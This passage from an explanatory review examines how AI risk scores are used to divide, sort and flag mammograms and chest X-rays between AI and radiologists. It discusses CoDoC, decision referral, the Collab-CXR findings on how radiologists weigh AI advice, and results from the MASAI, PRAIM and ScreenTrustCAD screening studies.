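With few past cases, many thresholds fit the data equally well. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing the estimates of *f* across similar scores. Smoothing did about as well as searching directly for the best thresholds on large datasets, and better on a small American one.

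Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on recorded decisions. The British test set covered 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. The table lists sensitivity, then specificity, for some of the main results.

| Test | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0%, 95.1% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
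| UK mammograms, double reading, set for specificity | 68.3%, 96.9% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| US mammograms, a different AI, single reading | 96.7%, 90.9% | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, best of five AIs for CoDoC | 89.2%, 67.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% |

When set for specificity, CoDoC did slightly better than double reading on both measures and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20% fewer.

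Per 1,000 women, the version set for sensitivity would find about 0.5 more cancers than double reading but falsely recall about 10 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as "non-inferior" because they allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points, which would be very large in a programme that recalls about 4% of women. The American result is also less certain than it looks, because the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

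The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people at screening centres in Dhaka, half of them used for testing. CoDoC improved specificity for three of the five commercial AIs by 1.7 to 5.0 points, with a radiologist reading roughly a quarter to a third of the X-rays. It did not significantly improve results for the two most accurate AIs. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate score ranges for handing cases to the radiologist and chose them using the test data itself. Even with this advantage, the results were hardly better than the AI alone.

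This result applies only to rules based on the score. Two X-rays can have the same score even though radiologists find one easy and the other hard, and CoDoC has to treat them alike. A rule that also used the image might tell them apart.

CoDoC can still respond to differences between patient groups if the groups tend to receive different scores. In the British data, the AI had much lower specificity than readers among women over 70. CoDoC sent more of these women's mammograms to the readers, although it had no information about age. That recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC did not outperform the readers in this group.

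### Decision referral in mammography

A German system uses two thresholds on the AI's score, an approach that Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) call decision referral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. It relies on the AI being most accurate at the extremes. The AI labels mammograms with very low scores as normal, and a radiologist reads the rest without seeing the AI's output. If the radiologist calls a mammogram normal but its score is very high, the system shows a warning, which the researchers call a safety net.

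They developed and tested the system on 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. The most demanding test used data from two sites excluded from training. It included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match the mix in real screening.

| Two new sites | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly labelled normal without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
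| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, cautious lower threshold | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
| Referral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, higher lower threshold | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the main version of decision referral was better than the radiologist on both. This is possible because the AI outperformed radiologists on the mammograms it scored most confidently, while radiologists kept the ones on which it was less reliable. The last three rows show that as the AI handles more mammograms without a radiologist, sensitivity falls and specificity rises.

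These results come from a simulation in which radiologists accept every label and warning. Real radiologists may dismiss a warning, as readers in the British CAD trial often dismissed correct prompts. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had found. The sensitivity of 87.2% therefore means that one radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers that two radiologists and a consensus meeting found. Cancers that both radiologists missed were not in the data, so the study cannot show whether the AI would catch them or label them normal.

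Later work has extended deferral to other diseases and to routine screening. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the AI was better at early scarring. Dividing the patients between them reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers AI in routine practice in Germany. The next section covers what such programmes have found.

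### Showing advice or handing over the whole decision

An alternative to dividing the cases is to give every case to a clinician who can also see the AI's answer. A clinician who correctly combined that answer with their own judgment would never do worse on average for having it, and would usually do better. Agarwal and colleagues used the chest X-ray readings in Collab-CXR to test how far radiologists fall short of this ideal. Their main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

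The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On average, seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate. The radiologists' accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain. Access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%.

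To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds before seeing the AI).

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the AI's prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent. Someone who combined the sources correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists' *b* was 0.26 and their *d* was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence much too little weight.

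They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 45%, and the AI's prediction would triple the odds for someone who had not seen the X-ray. If the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, the correct estimate may be as high as 71%. If it has only detected the same faint shadow the radiologist saw, the correct estimate is still 45%. With the fitted weights, the radiologist moves to about 53% either way, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

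Underweighting the AI would by itself only reduce its benefit. Ignoring the overlap can make radiologists less accurate, because it can move their estimates in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues divided the readings into three groups by what their theory predicted.

| Predicted effect of seeing the AI's answer | Share of readings | Observed change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 25.1% | −0.095 |
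| Could go either way | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Harm | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Error here is measured from 0 to 1 against the experts' yes-or-no verdict. Weighted by group size, the changes add up to almost zero. So advice from modern AI can also have opposite effects that cancel out on average, though in this analysis the effects depend on how the AI's evidence overlaps with the radiologist's, not directly on case difficulty.

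Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the radiologists' observed accuracy and the cost of their time. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's answer. Radiologists would usually do best seeing the AI's answer if they combined the evidence correctly.

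A hospital could do better by giving a case to the clinician or the AI alone than by showing the clinician advice they will misuse. In these data, radiologists outperformed the AI when it was uncertain, so its uncertainty helped identify cases to send to them. But using only one of the two loses information. The best possible combination of the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. If training could teach radiologists to combine the evidence better, more cases should go to radiologists with AI.

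The exact division of cases is unlikely to carry over to other settings. The AI was an academic model from 2019, and a more accurate one would probably be assigned more cases to read alone. The analysis also considered one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist reading an X-ray for one finding may notice another.

### What can go wrong in practice

A deferral rule depends on an estimate of how well clinicians perform, and that estimate can go out of date. In the invented example, handing the hard cases to the clinician stops being worthwhile if the clinician's accuracy on them falls from 70% to below 60%. Clinicians could lose practice because they see fewer cases, though they could also improve because they have more time for each one. Once the system is running, nobody records what a clinician would have decided on the AI's cases, so a change in how the two compare may go unnoticed. A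 programme could check by continuing to give a random sample of cases to both.

Data on individual clinicians are scarce, particularly for hard cancers. If a reader detects 70% of hard cancers, estimating that sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 such cases. A reader who interprets 5,000 screening mammograms a year in England would see about 60 women with cancer. If a quarter of those cancers are hard, collecting 80 would take more than five years, and the reader's skill may have changed by then.

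Most systems therefore pool data from many readers. Madras and colleagues suggest that pooling can work because people tend to make similar errors. Dvijotham and colleagues found some support for this in the British data, where CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader it had not been trained on. On average, sensitivity rose by 5.4 points and specificity by 0.9. But a pooled rule may still send a case to a reader who is worse at it than the AI.

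An AI can also be confidently wrong about images unlike those it was trained on, such as images from a new scanner. A confidence rule is most dangerous for these images, because it sends clinicians only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. If the AI gives a cancer a very low score, no clinician will look at the image. The German study tested images from three scanner manufacturers and left out the 12.3% from other manufacturers, so it provides no evidence on how the thresholds would work for those.

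Retuning the rule on local cases can help. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied their British-trained AI to an American population, its accuracy fell. After they retuned CoDoC on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them cancers, it outperformed both the AI and the local readers, with 55% fewer human readings. They report that tuning on as few as 40 local cases also helped. But retuning requires someone to notice that the images have changed and to collect cases with known outcomes.

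Finally, clinicians may behave differently if they know that only the hard cases reach them. Even if the system hides the AI's score, they can infer from the handover that the AI's result was uncertain, and perhaps that cancer is more likely. If an AI removed 63% of mammograms as normal without removing any cancers, cancer would be 2.7 times as common among the rest. Readers might then recall more women, as the radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues seem to have done when half of the women had cancer.

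The cancer rate among referred cases depends on the referral rule. Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among the mammograms their system referred as in screening overall, because the upper threshold had removed many of the obvious cancers. The referred cases would still be harder than usual. Neither their simulation nor CoDoC's could measure how readers would respond to this harder mix, since the recorded decisions came from readers working through ordinary lists.

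## What have screening programmes found when AI sorts the cases?

The simulations of deferral reused readers' past decisions. Since 2021, radiologists in Sweden and Germany have used AI to sort mammograms in routine screening. They found more cancers than with ordinary double reading and recalled about the same share of women. Results on interval cancers from MASAI, a large randomised trial, appeared in January 2026.

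### Four designs and what the reader sees

In the MASAI trial, the AI software Transpara scored examinations from 1 to 10, with about a tenth receiving each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists saw the score in the worklist before opening the images. After a first look, they turned on the AI's marks, which appeared only on examinations scored 8 to 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

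An AI can also dismiss the lowest-risk examinations, so that no radiologist sees them. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes Karin Dembrower and colleagues' 2020 simulation of this "no radiologist" stream, which suggested that AI could halve the workload. In the German PRAIM study, the software, Vara, tagged more than half of examinations as normal in the worklist, but radiologists still read them.

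PRAIM's software also had a safety net like the one Leibig and colleagues simulated. If the radiologist called a highly suspicious examination normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The radiologist saw no marks before the alert.

In the fourth design, the AI acts as a second reader. The radiologist first reads the examination without seeing the AI's result, so the result cannot influence that reading. If either the radiologist or the AI flags the examination, radiologists discuss it at a consensus meeting, where they can see what the AI found. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this design.

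### MASAI

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. The 16 radiologists read examinations from both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's to read.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 1.29 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.51). The recall rate was 2.1% with AI and 1.9% without it, and there were almost as many false positives in each group (772 and 765). Because only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings.

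Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. The AI group had 58 more invasive tumours of up to 20 mm and four fewer larger ones. Invasive lobular cancer, which can look subtle on a mammogram, was the exception to the general increase. Radiologists found 31 cases with AI and 40 without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and AI-supported screening met that standard because the whole confidence interval is below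 1.20. But the confidence interval is too wide to show that AI prevents interval cancers, and it doesn't rule out a 15% increase.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (*p* = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the group without AI (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

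Counting both screen-detected and interval cancers, the AI group had about 420 known cancers and the control group had 355. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly equal numbers of cancers, and a difference of 65 is more than chance would usually produce (*p* is about 0.02). So some women in the control group probably have undiagnosed cancers. If these turn up at a later screen, AI led to earlier diagnosis, and the measured gain in sensitivity understates the benefit. If some would never have caused harm, finding similar cancers in the AI group was overdiagnosis, and the gain overstates the benefit.

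The gain was larger late in the trial. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported an interim gain of 20% among the first 80,000 women. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones implies a gain of about 57% among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and trusting it more. The difference between the two parts of the trial could also be due to chance (*p* is about 0.16).

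### PRAIM

PRAIM was much larger than MASAI, with 461,818 women at 12 German sites, but it did not assign them at random. For each examination, radiologists chose between a viewer with AI and their usual viewer. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some used the AI viewer to read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to the usual one for the rest. This left the control group with too many suspicious examinations. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer, and in 59% of AI-supported examinations only one did.

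The researchers corrected for the readers' choices with a statistical model that accounted for who read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. After this adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 3.7% with AI and 3.8% without it.

The results depend heavily on the adjustment. In the raw data, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate was about 16% higher with AI, whereas after adjustment it was slightly lower. The researchers tested the model in simulations and tried several alternatives, with similar results, but no adjustment can guarantee that the groups were comparable in every other way.

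PRAIM's extra cancers also included more DCIS than MASAI's. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was DCIS and 0.4 was invasive, and the invasive increase could be due to chance. CAD produced a similar shift towards DCIS in American screening. PRAIM's 2025 results did not include interval cancers, which would help show whether finding more DCIS prevented any invasive disease.

### AI as the second reader

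Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and Lunit's AI independently assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women in ScreenTrustCAD. This let the researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same examinations. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9%) and led to 4% fewer recalls.

This design removes differences between groups of women, but it cannot show how replacing a radiologist would change the number of interval cancers. Every woman had all three assessments, so a cancer that only the second radiologist noticed could still lead to a recall.

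The consensus meeting may also have limited the benefit. A later analysis by Dembrower and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, suggests that radiologists gave less weight to a flag from the AI than to one from a colleague. Some women whose cancers only the AI had flagged may therefore not have been recalled for further tests.

The table compares AI-supported screening with double reading in the three studies.

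| | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 | 55,581 |
| Random assignment | Yes | No, readers chose | No, same women both ways |
| When readers saw the AI's findings | Score from the start, marks after a first look | "Normal" tag from the start, marks after dismissing a suspicious case | At the consensus meeting |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 v 5.0 | 6.7 v 5.7 (adjusted) | 4% more |
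| Recall rate | 2.1% v 1.9% | 3.7% v 3.8% (adjusted) | 4% lower |
| Human reading | 44% fewer readings | Two readers for every case | One first reader instead of two |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 v 1.76 | Not in the 2025 results | No separate groups to compare |

Hernström and colleagues also describe a Hungarian study of 15,953 women in which adding AI raised detection by about as much as it did in ScreenTrustCAD. They suggest that MASAI's gain may have been larger because its radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks while reading, or because the software was different. These studies cannot separate the two explanations.

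In Britain, researchers have tested Google's AI as a possible second reader but have not yet let it affect women's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first applied it to 115,973 old mammograms from five NHS services. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the AI alongside normal screening at 12 sites, on 9,266 cases. Because the new images differed from the old ones, the threshold for calling an examination suspicious had to change. Keeping the old threshold could have sent too many or too few women to the consensus meeting.

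### A low score does not mean an easy case

An AI risk score estimates how likely an examination is to show cancer, not how difficult it is to read. Among healthy women, risk score and difficulty tend to rise together, because a harmless lump that looks like a tumour gets a high score and is hard to dismiss. Among women with cancer, they tend to go in opposite directions, because an obvious tumour gets a high score while a subtle one, which is harder to find, may get a low score. The low-score group therefore includes the easiest healthy cases and some of the hardest cancers.

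This pattern was strong in the Norwegian data that Larsen and colleagues analysed with the same version of Transpara. Two radiologists working without AI had found about 88% of the cancers with a score of 10, but only 47% of those with lower scores. Many of the cancers they missed were probably invisible at the time.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. If a programme has two radiologists read the top-scoring cases, upgrading would give them more of the cancers that readers usually find, but no more of those they usually miss.

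MASAI's interim report shows how many cancers radiologists found at each level of risk in the AI group.

| AI score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10, not in the top 1% | 2,385 | Two | 72 | 33 |
| 10, in the top 1% | 490 | Two | 136 | 4 |

Three-quarters of the examinations contained only six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. But the table counts only cancers found at screening, so it would omit a subtle cancer that the single reader missed in an examination scored 3. It therefore cannot show how many cancers were in the low-risk group.

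*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports that a second reader raises detection by 6% to 15%. Applying the higher figure to the 36 cancers found at scores of 1 to 9 suggests that using one reader instead of two missed about five cancers. Even if a second reader had found 50% more, 18 would have been missed, while the AI group as a whole had 41 more cancers detected than the control group. A second reader may add little at low scores because the same cancers are hard for everyone. Such correlated errors limit how much an aid can help, but here they also reduce the number of cancers missed by removing a reader.

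In PRAIM, the software tagged examinations in both groups, so the two can be compared. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, 16 more than they did.

Radiologists may have overlooked some of these cancers because the tag reassured them, as a missing prompt did in the reader studies. However, the difference is only borderline significant, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, so they may have switched to the usual viewer when a tagged examination looked doubtful. They also recalled a slightly higher share of women with tagged examinations in the AI group (1.2%) than in the control group (1.1%), whereas reluctance to recall would probably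 have lowered that share.

The PRAIM researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The workload would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower and the detection rate 16.7% higher, close to the 17.6% increase achieved with radiologists reading everything. Radiologists had read about 7,700 tagged examinations twice each, and recalled 95 women, for every cancer they found among them.

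Those figures are good evidence for dismissing the lowest-risk examinations, but they leave out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. They also combine losses among women whose examinations the AI tags as normal with gains among other women. A woman in the tagged group who has a subtle cancer gets no benefit from the safety net, and under full dismissal neither radiologist would read her examination.

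MASAI may provide some of the missing evidence. Its lead investigator, Kristina Lång, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the AI on the control group's examinations. This will show how well two readers without AI did on low-scoring examinations, the comparison needed to measure the harm from using only one reader. The team is also checking which interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram.

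Screening programmes can also use AI scores to offer extra tests to women whose mammograms looked normal to radiologists. In the Swedish trial *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, women could take part if their mammogram was negative but their AI score was in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned them to an MRI scan or to no scan. This method selects women whose cancers are hard for radiologists to detect but not for the AI, so it still misses women whose cancers are hard for both.

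### How sorting changes the reader's work

Sorting also changes how often a reader sees cancer. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe gave an example in a July 2025 editorial, quoted by Hall. If about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, removing half of the examinations, nearly all of them normal, raises the share with cancer among the rest to only about 0.8%.

The share of images that contain a target matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

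Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

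The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should be more motivated when they believe a real patient is waiting.

If the trend in both experiments held at screening rates, doubling the share of cancers would reduce misses by 3 or 4 percentage points. In the experiments, misses fell by roughly 10 to 14 points for each tenfold increase in frequency. The reduction may be smaller in screening, because Evans and colleagues' test cases raised the share of cancers in the clinic from about 0.3% to 1%, and they considered that change too small to affect the radiologists.

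The sorting in MASAI changed the frequency of cancer among the examinations being read much more than Wolfe's example does. Radiologists in the control group found cancer in about one examination in 200. In the AI group, the rate was one in 14 at a score of 10 and one in 5,000 at scores of 1 to 7. The radiologists could also see which risk group they were reading. The trial's designers hoped this would lead them to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

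This deliberate bias, if it worked, would improve results overall because most cancers have high scores. But the radiologist would also be least suspicious when reading a subtle cancer with a low score. The total number of false positives hardly changed in MASAI. The control group's results by score are still needed to show whether misses and false alarms moved in the intended directions.

Readers also spend less time on examinations that the AI tags as normal. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for these examinations, 30 seconds for those without a tag or alert, and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Examinations tagged as normal may be quicker to read anyway, because they usually contain nothing suspicious. PRAIM did not record reading times in the control group, so it cannot show how much of the difference the tag caused.

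In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Wolfe says that removing a quarter or a third of cases from radiologists' workload would save substantial time. He notes that in the eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists, the AI could have labelled half of the normal mammograms as normal without missing a cancer. That study had only 75 cancers, so the AI's true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

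### Why do these results look better than CAD's?

One explanation is that modern AI is more accurate than CAD. CAD placed so many false prompts that radiologists would have had to dismiss thousands for each extra cancer found. In PRAIM, the safety net showed about ten false alerts for each cancer found. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of its 2,233 alerts and recalled 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer.

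The PRAIM researchers say that all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be an overestimate, because the second radiologist could have reported some of them without an alert. If half would have been found anyway, there would still have been only about 20 false alerts per extra cancer. A radiologist who sees so few false alerts has much better reason to take each alert seriously.

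Readers reject many of the AI's warnings. In PRAIM they rejected just over half of the alerts, and in MASAI they recalled about 39% of the women in the 1% rated highest risk, although they had been told to recall most of them. This kept false positives low. Some of the women they did not recall may have had cancer, and follow-up is needed to find out how many.

The AI's role has also changed: CAD marked places on an image, while the newer systems determine how many people read it, indicate how suspicious it is, or prompt readers to reconsider a decision to dismiss it. This change explains most of the reduction in workload. Its contribution to detection is less clear, because no programme has compared these designs using the same AI.

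Comparing MASAI with the English CAD trial partly separates the effect of the software's accuracy from the effect of its role. Both trials compared a largely single-reader system with double reading. In the English trial, one reader with CAD found almost exactly as many cancers as two readers but recalled more women. MASAI's radiologists found 29% more cancers than double reading, with a small, non-significant rise in recalls. Because the comparisons were similar, the software's greater accuracy is probably the main reason for MASAI's better result, although MASAI also kept a second reader for the highest-risk women.

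MASAI compared AI with two radiologists, a harder standard to beat than in the American studies of CAD, which compared one radiologist with CAD to one without it. The radiologist Wendie Berg told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that replacing a second human reader in Europe was "an excellent use case for AI". American programmes normally have only one reader, so MASAI does not show how much AI would add there, or whether it could safely save work.

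Timing may favour the newer studies. Part of their gain may be a one-off surplus of cancers that earlier screens had missed, as in Nishikawa's example, and Lång and colleagues raise this possibility for MASAI. The trial measured detection at the first screen with AI, whereas Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from CAD even after leaving out each radiologist's first year with it. Some of MASAI's 29% gain may therefore disappear at the next screen. The gain would still have value, since a cancer found one round earlier may still be small. But an increase in detection at the first screen is a poor guide to how many extra cancers AI will find each year.
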